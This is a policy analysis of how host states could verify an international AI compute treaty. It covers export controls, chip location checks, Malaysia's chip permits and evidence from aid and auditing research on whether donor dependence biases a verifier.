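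A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in somebody else's data centre, as the four engineers with suitcases of hard drives did in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also applies to customers from other countries under an American arms embargo, and to subsidiaries of all these companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

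The new rule requires a data centre operator to trace a customer to its ultimate parent, because the name on the contract may belong to a local subsidiary, as it did in the engineers' case. A national authority would have to do the same work under a treaty, and an operator that already does it for Washington could easily do it for its own government.

But the rule makes operators look much harder at Chinese customers, who can put a data centre's chip supply at risk, than at American ones. It also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many buyers with American parent companies. A Malaysian company that builds a data centre in Johor may therefore need a licence for chips that an American-owned company nearby can import without one. The exporter must still report the exempt shipments to Washington, so the American government will know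 about both data centres, while the Malaysian government will know only what its own laws require the companies to tell it.

Licence conditions can go further than a list of customers. In January 2026 the United States began to consider some chip exports to China itself case by case. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. Under a 2024 scheme, a foreign data centre could obtain general permission to import chips if it agreed, among other things, to let American officials review the site. This provides for real inspection on the host state's territory, but by officials of the supplier state.

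The supplier has few export control officers. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that the Bureau had only one for South-East Asia and Australia. One officer cannot track hundreds of thousands of chips by visiting them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether governments have the capacity to enforce the November rule.

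### Chips that report where they are

Location checks could make up for some of the missing inspectors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and that customers could choose whether to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported chips.

The method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip that passes this test from a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres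 away at its nearest point. A cheat could delay the answer but not speed up the signal, so to fool the test they would have to extract the chip's secret key or tamper with its software.

This would be a cheap way for a host state to keep a chip register up to date, because it would show when a chip had left the country, but not who was using it or what for. Its usefulness would also depend on who runs the servers and receives the results. Nvidia's version uses Nvidia's servers and would cover only Nvidia's chips, so a state with 10,000 Nvidia chips and 3,000 Huawei chips would know at most where the Nvidia chips were.

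China distrusts location checks on chips. In July 2025, after American politicians called for them, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a "back door". Nvidia denied it. The regulator may have wanted to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, but its worry had some basis, because a chip that reports to a foreign company can reveal more than its location.

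### Malaysia enforces an American rule

Malaysia has gone further than most host states in checking AI hardware. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American-made high-performance AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would immediately need a permit.

The ministry could do this under an existing law, Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The Act requires permits for a list of goods with military uses, which did not include AI chips. But it also has a catch-all clause for unlisted goods, under which a company that knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse its goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. The ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

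Washington's wishes played a part. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure the servers reached the right data centres. Earlier in July, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting restrictions on chip exports to Malaysia. Malaysia also had its own reasons, since it did not want to lose a fast-growing data centre industry or become known as a smuggling route.

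The permit gives Malaysia some of what a national authority would need for verification. Officials now have a legal reason to ask about a crate of AI servers, and exporters must explain where it is going. Over time, the customs service will learn what such servers look like and which traders deal in them.

But the rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so it would not have caught the four engineers, who left the servers where they were and took the results home. It also covers only American chips. Under this announcement, a trader would not need the permit to send equally powerful Huawei chips from Malaysia to a third country. This omission made little difference in 2025, when Malaysia had few if any Huawei AI chips, but it would matter under a treaty that limited all chips above a certain power.

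Enforcing the American rule did not earn Malaysia lasting trust either. Sixteen months later, Washington named it among the five countries that now need licences because of the risk that chips will end up in China. American officials may have concluded that the permits were not working, or they may have wanted control over the chips whatever Malaysia did. Either way, Malaysia had no say in the decision, because it was enforcing rules that Washington could change on its own.

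### What China offers instead

China's proposals are mostly about testing models. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, and for governments to share information about threats. It also suggests ways to trace AI services to make misuse harder. Its ideas for helping developing countries include platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments.

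Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results. If China and Laos did this for AI, a Chinese chatbot that passed its tests in China could be sold in Laos without being tested again. Governments do this with medicines and electrical goods, and it makes sense for a regulator that has no AI engineers. Most of the results would come from China, because Laos has few models and few people to test them.

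Laos would then be relying on Chinese ideas of what to test for. Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, the provider of a public chatbot needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a manual check, testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, which might worry any regulator, and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which matters to the Chinese government and perhaps to Laos, but not to Brazil.

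Still, this part of China's offer could help with the milder kind of agreement, which requires a safety assessment before a powerful model is released. In September 2025, the same standards committee published a framework that lists loss of human control and help with making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons among the risks of AI. If governments agreed on tests for those dangers, recognizing each other's results would save them a great deal of work. But each government would need to be confident that the others tested their own companies' models strictly.

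The United States has taken part in similar work. In November 2024 it helped to found a network of government AI safety institutes, which later tested models jointly in several languages. Kenya was the only African country among the ten founding members, which did not include China. A host state cannot use American or Chinese model tests to find out what is happening in a data centre, because testing begins only when somebody hands over a finished model. A company that had trained a model in secret would not hand it over.

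The 2025 plan discusses hardware mainly as something to build, calling for more data centres and common standards for computing power. The standards are meant to help countries build and connect infrastructure, but a common measure of compute would also be useful to a treaty, because the parties would have to count chips of different makes on the same scale. The plan contains no chip register or inspections, and WAICO has no known power to inspect its members. China could give some of its promised 5,000 training places to customs officers or data centre auditors, but the courses it has publicised so far appear to cover AI and its governance more generally.

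Ordinary Chinese customs equipment may be more useful for verification than any of this diplomacy. Nuctech, a partly state-owned Chinese company, makes X-ray cargo scanners and says it has supplied more than 170 countries and regions. Scanners that can find cigarettes in a container can also find servers. China's transport ministry runs LOGINK, a platform that tracks ships and cargo and has agreements with more than 20 foreign ports. The State Department's notice offers an alternative to the "insecure" logistics platform of "strategic competitors", which is probably LOGINK. Host states that worry about who would see their data in the American system have the same reason to worry about the Chinese one.

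### One supplier's rules and an agreement that binds both

Together, the two offers cover some of the work that a host state would have to do under a treaty.

| What a host state would need | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| A register of data centres and chips | The Panama system could record arrivals, and licences record American chips for Washington | Customs scanners, but no chip register |
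| The identity of those who rent compute | Data centre operators must look for Chinese customers | No known help |
| Records of training runs | No known help | No known help, since the proposed tests cover finished models |
| Officials who can receive inspectors | Training for customs officers, but none for data centre inspections | General AI courses |

The American offer is clearly more useful than the Chinese one for finding hardware and customers. But most of what it reveals helps enforce American export controls, and a host state that enforces them well could still be very bad at verifying a treaty.

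For example, the strict proposal would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An American company with 10,000 H100s in Malaysia could complete such a run in about three days. The run would break the treaty, but it would not break the November rule or need a Malaysian permit, because no chips would leave the country and no Chinese customer would be involved. A Chinese company might rent part of the same data centre for a small, properly declared run that the treaty allowed. That could break the American rule if the operator had no licence. An official who knew only the export controls would stop the Chinese company's run and miss the American company's, even though only the American run broke the treaty.

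Under export controls, a data centre reports to its supplier or to Washington, which decides what to do about a breach, whereas under a treaty it would report to the national authority, which would report to an inspectorate answerable to all the parties. China could not rely on even accurate American licence files to show that American companies were keeping the rules, because the files are not designed to record breaches by those companies.

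A host state can get into trouble with one power by enforcing the other's rules. In May 2025, after the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A host state enforcing a treaty that both powers had signed would have a much better answer to such a threat, because Beijing would have accepted the same rules.

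The skills would carry over to impartial verification, but the rules would not. A customs officer who can recognise an American AI server can learn to recognise a Chinese one, and an operator who can trace a shell company to Shenzhen can trace another to Delaware. Malaysia could base its permit on a chip's power instead of its American origin with a small change to the wording. It would also need sales records from suppliers of both countries' chips and access to the customer files of both countries' companies. Until a treaty requires this disclosure, the host states with the most practice in checking AI hardware will have gained it mainly by looking for Chinese buyers of American chips.

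## How could the source of help make a verifier partial?

A host state that depends on one power for its AI might go easy on that power's firms when it checks them. Four claims have to be true for this to happen:

1. The host depends on the donor.
2. The donor would dislike a finding against itself or its firms.
3. The donor can punish the host for such a finding, or reward it for keeping quiet.
4. The host expects this and softens its checks.

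All four are plausible, but each fails in some cases, so the argument is much stronger for some hosts than for others.

### How much the host depends

Nearly every state gets its most advanced AI from one of the two powers. Many governments have started their own "sovereign AI" projects in response, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which about 70 per cent of such projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from Stanford researchers. Sovereign AI products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give a country more say over where its systems are and whose law applies to them, but not over the underlying technology.

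Dependence on a supplier matters less if another is available. A ministry that rents a chatbot to draft letters could switch in a week. Hardware is harder to switch, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that market shares can hide dependence. A government might buy servers from five companies and find Nvidia chips in all of them. Even a second chip designer adds little protection if both use the same factory, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

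An open-weight model is a better safeguard, if the host can run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Brazil could afford that, but Malawi would struggle to.

### Whether the donor would mind

Governments do not always protect their own companies. The United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. It also indicted three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China, a case described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Washington would surely have welcomed a report of that scheme from a host state.

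But the alleged smuggling helped China. The US government might see a forbidden training run quite differently if the run put an American company ahead of its Chinese competitors, especially if an American agency had paid for it.

A donor may also want a verifier that the other side believes. If the United States wanted China to keep to a treaty, it would have to convince Beijing that American firms in Malaysia were complying too. A host that never criticised an American firm would not be convincing. A donor that obeys the rules therefore has something to gain from honest checks and fairly little to lose. But checks matter most when a donor plans to cheat, and such a donor has the opposite interest.

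### What the donor could do

A government can cut off foreign access to AI models quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, and foreign users got the more widely used model back on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski infer that a government could restore access selectively and ask for something in return, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of that kind. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Beijing could restrict its own companies' future models in the same way.

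However, officials reportedly issued the order because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, not as a punishment. The order shows that Washington can cut off foreign users, but not whether it would do so because of an inspection report.

The threat also varies with the product. A cloud service can stop overnight, but chips in the host's own building would keep working. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports Nvidia's statement that its chips have no "kill switch". A donor of chips that was angry about a finding would have to withhold the next delivery, spare parts or software updates.

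Punishing a host can also hurt the donor. American AI companies earn more and more from foreign users, and coercion encourages customers to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The possibility that Washington might deny access to GPS in a crisis helped persuade Europe and China to build their own systems. Cutting off a host just after it had reported an American firm would also look like an admission of guilt. A slow licence or a generous new grant would attract less attention, since the donor would not have to explain either. A donor may also not act on its threats. Washington had not carried out its threat against Kazakhstan by late October.

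### What the host expects

A host may soften its checks because it expects the donor to object, even if the donor has made no threat. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues that reliance on foreign providers can narrow a government's choices even when nobody openly coerces it.

An experiment on pollution audits shows how strongly this sort of dependence can affect reporting. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants and changed the system for half of them. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. A separate agency repeated a random fifth of the measurements, and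 in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Auditors were 80 per cent less likely to do this under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result. Dependence may also have made auditors less thorough. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of the measurements.

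States differ from the Gujarat auditors, whose clients could hire someone else, because a government has laws, courts, newspapers and other foreign partners. The experiment also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the central payment achieved by itself. But the auditors were protecting fees of a few hundred dollars, while a host government could lose the computer systems its hospitals run on.

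The host's fear may also never influence the people who do the checking. For example, a customs officer who finds undeclared chips may report them before anyone in the foreign ministry hears about it.

### Leniency and harshness

A host can be partial in two ways. It can treat the donor's firms more gently than the evidence warrants, leaving real breaches unreported, or treat the rival's firms more harshly, accusing companies that have done nothing wrong. A host can be lenient without being harsh. Its reports about the rival's firms are then all true, but the rival still has a grievance, because the host would not have reported the same breach by one of the donor's firms.

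The argument from dependence predicts only leniency. Harshness needs another cause, such as a reward for catching the rival.

Research on human rights criticism suggests that a verifier's friendships and rivalries might make it partial. The political scientist Rochelle Terman, interviewed in UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, says that leaders usually criticise friends only when they care strongly about the principle at stake, but condemn rivals whether they care about it or not, because doing so gives them an advantage. But a state does not become China's rival just by relying on American chips. Kazakhstan, which takes help from both powers, has reason to be lenient to both.

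### Five routes to bias

Fear of losing AI is only one way in which help could affect a verifier.

| Route | Effect on the donor's firms | Effect on the rival's firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing compute or services | Leniency | None, unless the donor also rewards reports about the rival |
| Tools that work better on some hardware | Depends on whose chips the firm uses | Depends on whose chips the firm uses |
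| Training in what counts as suspicious | Leniency, because officials ask fewer questions | Harshness |
| Donor access to the host's data | Leniency | One-sided scrutiny, which can become harshness |
| Officials' career ties | Leniency | Usually none |

**Tools.** Attestation lets a chip produce signed proof of what it is and what software it runs. *TrustMee* (2026) describes it as still specific to each manufacturer, with Intel, AMD and Arm all using different systems. Nvidia's location software would likewise cover only Nvidia's chips, starting with the newest. An authority with no other tool could miss a Chinese company's Huawei chips, which would favour the American donor's rival. If both powers' companies rented Nvidia servers, the software would work equally well on both. Any imbalance would be unintended, but a company whose breaches were repeatedly detected might not believe that.

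A donor can also design a tool to detect only one kind of breach. In November Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text calling for a mechanism that helps verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". Such a mechanism would not have to detect a forbidden training run by an American company. Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards on 30 November and said it was working with Congress and the Trump administration (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, 2026). No host state seems to have had a comparable say.

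A hidden flaw would be worse, because the host could be lenient without knowing it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a country helping to develop a verification tool could secretly build in a "backdoor" that lets it feign compliance. An independent operator would not remove that flaw, though it could reduce other conflicts of interest. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, run the servers for location checks. China would probably not consider such an operator independent.

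Training could make a verifier partial. American export guidance gives companies a list of "red flags" that require them to ask more questions about a sale. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend searching company records for hidden links to firms on American restriction lists. An official who learned from this material, or who knew only the export controls, might look hard at Chinese tenants and miss what American ones were doing. A Chinese course could have the opposite effect.

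Some of what a donor teaches applies to everybody. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working copies of servers that carried real-looking serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to verify people's credentials, check that the equipment works and look for signs of label tampering.

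A donor with access to the national authority's data would learn that inspectors were interested in one of the donor's own companies before the host had decided what to report. It could then warn the company or call the minister. It could also send the host tips about the rival's firms and none about its own. Even if every tip were accurate, the host's findings would be one-sided. The American cargo-checking project in Panama leaves open whether the United States would have this kind of access.

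An official who hopes to work for Microsoft or Huawei has a reason not to embarrass the company. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but their own results show that better incentives can change what auditors report. A former Huawei engineer may be the only person in a small authority who understands Huawei's logs, so excluding her to remove a possible bias could make the authority worse at finding breaches.

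### A worked example

Suppose a company breaks a treaty rule in a host state. Let *d* be the chance that the host notices the breach, and *r* the chance that it reports a breach it has noticed. The chance that the inspectorate hears of the breach from the host is then *d* × *r*. All the figures here are illustrative.

| | *d* | *r* | Breaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help, either power's firms | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
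| With help, the donor's firms | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24% |
| With help, the rival's firms | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% |

Help makes the host lenient towards the donor's firms, but the host still reports more than twice as many of those firms' breaches as it did without help. This makes cheating less attractive to both sides. Suppose a company earned $10 million from a breach and kept the money even if caught. With a 9 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed about $111 million to deter the breach. At 24 per cent the fine falls to about $42 million, and at 54 per cent to about $19 million. Someone who cared only about deterring breaches would therefore want the host to accept the help.

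The rival might reject the result, because its companies would be more than twice as likely as the donor's to be reported for the same conduct. Terman, writing in Public Seminar, found that criticism from allies is more credible, while criticism from adversaries often provokes defiance. By the same logic, a host's most believable report would be one against its own donor.

The rival would find it hard to prove partiality. If each side's firms committed ten breaches, a partial host would on average report two or three by the donor's firms and five or six by the rival's. The same counts could equally result from more cheating by the rival's firms. About one time in nine, chance would make the counts equal or reverse them, even though the host was partial. The rival would therefore probably base its suspicion on the host's dependence, which it can see, and might distrust even an impartial host.

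### When the host reports

A simple model can explain why *r* might fall. The host reports a breach when the value of its credibility exceeds the expected punishment. The expected punishment is the chance that the donor retaliates, multiplied by what the host would then lose. For example, a 5 per cent chance of losing services worth $100 million gives an expected punishment of $5 million.

A host that values its credibility has more reason to report a breach if someone else may discover it. Suppose the host would lose $20 million in trust and investment if others learned that it had kept quiet. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, silence has an expected cost of $2 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the host says nothing. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected cost rises to $8 million, and reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

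In this model, an *r* of 0.4 means the condition holds for four in ten of the breaches the host notices. These breaches might well be the minor ones, since a donor has little reason to punish anyone over a late form. The 24 per cent in the example could then be misleadingly high, because the host would report paperwork errors but not secret training runs.

### False accusations

The example so far assumes that every breach the host notices is real. Suppose instead that inspectors visit 100 sites run by each power's firms, that five of each hundred hide a breach, and that 5 per cent of the honest sites look guilty. With the same *d* and *r*, the host would on average make 2.7 true and 4.3 false accusations against the rival's firms, and 1.2 true and 1.9 false ones against the donor's. Leniency therefore also spares the donor's honest firms some of the false accusations that the rival's honest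 firms face.

Harshness towards the rival would make this much worse. If one-sided training made 15 per cent of the rival's honest sites look guilty, false accusations against its firms would rise to about 13, while true ones would stay at 2.7. About five in six accusations would be wrong, so the rival would have good reason to reject them all.

One way to detect AI training is to watch how much electricity a site uses, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published estimate of how often this method mistakes other work for training. Power readings alone cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, so a university running a simulation could be wrongly suspected of training AI.

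Because a report can be mistaken, the threat of punishment also affects how sure the host should be before reporting. Suppose that a correct report is worth $8 million to the host's credibility and that a mistaken one costs it $8 million. Without any threat of punishment, the host should report whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. If reporting the donor's firm also carries an expected punishment of $5 million, the host has to be about 81 per cent sure. It would then require stronger evidence against the donor's firm than against firms it could report without punishment, even if every official involved thought of this as ordinary caution.

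### Foreign investment without aid

Host states could be partial even if neither power gave them any help. A large data centre brings rent, taxes and some jobs, so a government may hesitate to accuse the company that owns it. Nor does the government control the company just because it operates there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Vietnamese companies to one position in the AI supply chain and Vietnam's territory to four, but neither kind of link establishes government control by itself, as Liu and Turobov point out. The host can close a data centre but can hardly move it, and the owner can build its next one in another country.

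This objection is largely right. If American investment had already lowered *r* to 0.4 for American firms, the unaided host would report 4 per cent of their breaches and 9 per cent of Chinese firms' breaches. Help that raised *d* to 0.6 would increase these to the earlier figures of 24 and 54 per cent. The ratio would be the same with or without help, so help would have widened the gap in percentage points without making the host any less fair.

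However, investment does not always make a host favour one side. A host with large American and Chinese data centres might have an *r* of 0.4 for both, and report 24 per cent of each side's breaches. It would treat both sides equally, though it would leave most breaches unreported. Help from only one power could then make it partial. Aid is often hard to separate from investment, since much of what both powers offer comes as a company's data centre.

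### Inspectors who make their own findings

An international inspectorate could check the host's claims itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access to data centres can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as usable now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using security cameras, inspecting for undeclared clusters, and checking building designs for hidden rooms.

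If the inspectorate had a 50 per cent chance of finding any breach by itself, its chance of learning of a breach, from the host or from its own work, would rise to 62 per cent for the donor's firms and 77 per cent for the rival's. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15. It might shrink further, because a host that expected the inspectorate to discover unreported breaches would have more reason to report them.

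That calculation leaves out the host's influence on the inspectorate's chances. Host officials compile the declarations and escort the inspectors. Physical inspections also take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends limiting them to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. The host would then remain the main check on smaller sites.

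Inspectors also rely on governments for information about where to look. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, used satellite images and documents from member states in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. The paper proposes that the United States and China also each run their own verification, so neither would have to trust a host that depended on the other. But each would search mainly for the other's breaches. An inspectorate that relied on their tips would get balanced information only if both powers had good intelligence in the host state.

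## Do recipients of aid favour the donor?

No host state has yet had to decide whether to report its AI supplier for breaking a treaty, so the evidence comes from other fields. Most of it concerns votes at the United Nations, because the voting records cover nearly every country and go back to 1946. But a vote is very different from an inspection report. Pollution auditors, election observers and data protection officials do work closer to verification, though there is less evidence about them.

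### Seats on the Security Council

Ten of the UN Security Council's fifteen members are temporary, serving for two years with no immediate re-election. A temporary member's vote therefore becomes valuable to a donor on a known date and loses that value two years later, while the country's need for aid stays much the same. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this rotation to test whether the United States was paying for influence, comparing the American aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001.

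On average, aid was 59 per cent higher during a country's time on the Council, or about $16 million more for a typical member. That average is imprecise, but the timing supports it. Aid rose in the year a country was elected, stayed high during its term and then fell back. It had not risen in the year before the election. The increase was also larger when more was at stake. Members got nearly 170 per cent more aid in the years when The New York Times mentioned the Council most, and nothing extra in the years when it mentioned the Council least. Countries campaign for a seat years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

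Some of the money came from Washington indirectly, through UNICEF, the UN children's agency. UNICEF gave members 63 per cent more in the most newsworthy years, and every head of the agency since 1947 had been American. A development bank might likewise reward a host state that kept quiet about an American company.

Kuziemko and Werker measured what the United States paid but could not test whether the aid changed votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without the money, and sponsors usually withdraw a resolution that is going to fail. In early 2003 the United States pressed six undecided members of the Council to approve an invasion of Iraq, including Angola, Cameroon, Guinea and Pakistan, which all received American aid. It stopped seeking approval when it could not find the nine votes it needed, so recipients can evidently refuse a donor on a matter of war, at least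 when others refuse too.

A recipient that opposes its donor can lose aid. When Yemen voted in November 1990 against authorising force against Iraq, an American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he had ever cast. The United States soon cut about $70 million in aid to Yemen.

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines the exchange of aid for votes more directly, using how members actually voted from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more American aid, while less friendly states that did so received loans from the International Monetary Fund. Funding therefore seems to have depended on how members voted as well as on their holding a seat.

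### American aid and the General Assembly

Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a government gives up little by voting with a donor. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006) compared American aid to 143 countries with their votes between 1973 and 2002. They concluded that aid bought votes, but that the kind of aid mattered. The clearest effects came from budget support, which a government can spend more or less as it likes, and from grants that the recipient did not have to spend on American goods. Aid for particular projects had no reliable effect. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 members.

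Ten per cent more "programme aid", a broad category that includes budget support, raised the share of votes on which a country agreed with the United States by only about 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, doubling the aid would change one or two votes in a hundred. On the votes that the State Department had labelled important, the effects of budget support and untied grants were more than twice as large.

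A data centre is a project, and both American packages and Chinese state loans require the buyer to spend heavily on the donor's products. Judging by this study, such help should win less political support than the same amount in cash. But a government can replace lost cash more easily than a lost data centre, which gives the supplier power that annual aid totals would not show.

### Buying votes or rewarding friends

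Suppose a country elects a president who admires the United States. The country then votes with the United States more often at the UN, and the US government, which likes the new president, sends more aid. Aid and voting agreement rise together, although the aid did not change any votes.

The votes may also come before the aid. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, found that among 93 developing countries, those that voted more often with the United States received larger aid commitments from rich donors. Researchers have studied the link between aid and votes since at least 1964, when a study connected American aid to votes on admitting communist China to the UN. According to *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020), researchers are still trying to identify the mechanism.

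In their study of American aid, Dreher and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which earlier research had found did not reward countries for their votes. If these four donors and the United States all give a country more aid at the same time, it is probably because the country needs more. If the country then votes with the United States more often, friendship with Washington probably did not cause the increase in aid. Programme aid still appeared to influence votes under this test.

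The test has two weaknesses. Aid from the four donors predicted American aid poorly, which makes the result shaky. The test also measures the effect of aid that the United States gave because a country needed it, but a donor that wants to buy votes has a different motive and may state its terms clearly.

Evidence from the Security Council's rotation deals with this problem better, because the calendar decides when a country's influence ends, but it covers only the donor's behaviour. The case that donors try to buy influence is therefore stronger than the case that recipients favour them in return, although the United States would probably not have kept paying for decades if it had got nothing.

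### Chinese aid

The research on China has the same gap. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) tested whether African countries' votes at the UN predicted what China gave them, using data on 2,647 projects in 50 countries between 2000 and 2013. Countries that voted with China ten percentage points more often received about 51 per cent more in grants. Finance on terms closer to the market's did not follow votes in this way, but went to countries that traded more with China or produced oil. The four African states that recognised Taiwan throughout the period received nothing from China.

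Chinese funding for a data centre could fall into either group. The researchers counted a loan as aid-like if it was meant for development and its terms were subsidised enough. A state loan at 2 per cent over 20 years would probably qualify, but Alibaba's commercial data centres in Malaysia would not. The dataset also has no recorded value for 41 per cent of the projects. Most of these were probably small, because large loans usually had a recorded value.

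Studies disagree on whether Chinese money changes votes. Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that Chinese commercial aid led recipients to align with China in the General Assembly. *Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment* examined loans to African governments between 2000 and 2020 and found that more debt to China was associated with slightly less support for China, after correcting for the possibility that China lends more to friendly countries.

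Membership of the Belt and Road Initiative does not seem to have had a lasting effect either. *Blame It on China?* (2025) examined General Assembly votes from 1980 to 2024 and found that countries moved briefly towards China in 2013, the year the programme began. Participants later stayed closer to China than other countries did, but mainly because the others moved away.

A borrower may even turn to the donor's rivals. *Shifting political influence* argues that states in debt to China move towards Western positions at the UN during a debt crisis. They may do so because they then need help from Western governments or from lenders that those governments strongly influence. Dependence on a donor may therefore weaken when the donor's help becomes a burden. A host state that could not pay for its Chinese data centre might become more willing to report a Chinese company.

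The best evidence that China pays for influence also comes from rotating posts, in this case the chairmanships of the African Union and ASEAN. *Strategies of a Rising Power* (Chen 2025) found that governments in the chair received seven times more commitments from Chinese government agencies than other members did. The effect appeared only when the lender was tied to the Chinese government and the recipient to the host government. China and the United States thus seem to behave similarly as donors when a small state briefly becomes important. A national authority about to report on one of their companies would be important in the same way.

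### A vote about a broken agreement

The American-led and Chinese-led AI resolutions of 2024 passed without a vote, so they can't show whether recipients sided with their suppliers. A vote on nuclear inspections is a closer parallel to an AI treaty.

In July 2005 the United States agreed to help India with civilian nuclear power, which American law had long prohibited. That September, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted on whether Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement. India had good relations with Iran, and many expected it to abstain, but it voted with the United States. Before another vote on Iran in early 2006, the American ambassador in Delhi warned publicly that the nuclear deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India again voted with the United States.

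India said it had decided independently, and it may have, since IAEA inspectors had documented years of undeclared nuclear work in Iran. The resolution also passed easily both times, so India's vote did not decide the outcome. Still, India wanted technology from the United States and came under open pressure over a finding of breach. The pressure was to condemn Iran, an adversary of the United States, whereas fear of losing a donor's AI would mostly make a host state lenient toward the donor.

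### Auditors who depended on the firms they checked

The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest evidence on how dependence affects factual reporting. False reports that a plant was within the legal limit fell by 80 per cent once plants no longer chose and paid their own auditors.

Ordinary auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. The auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. A lenient national authority might similarly report a few late forms at the donor's data centres but no serious breach.

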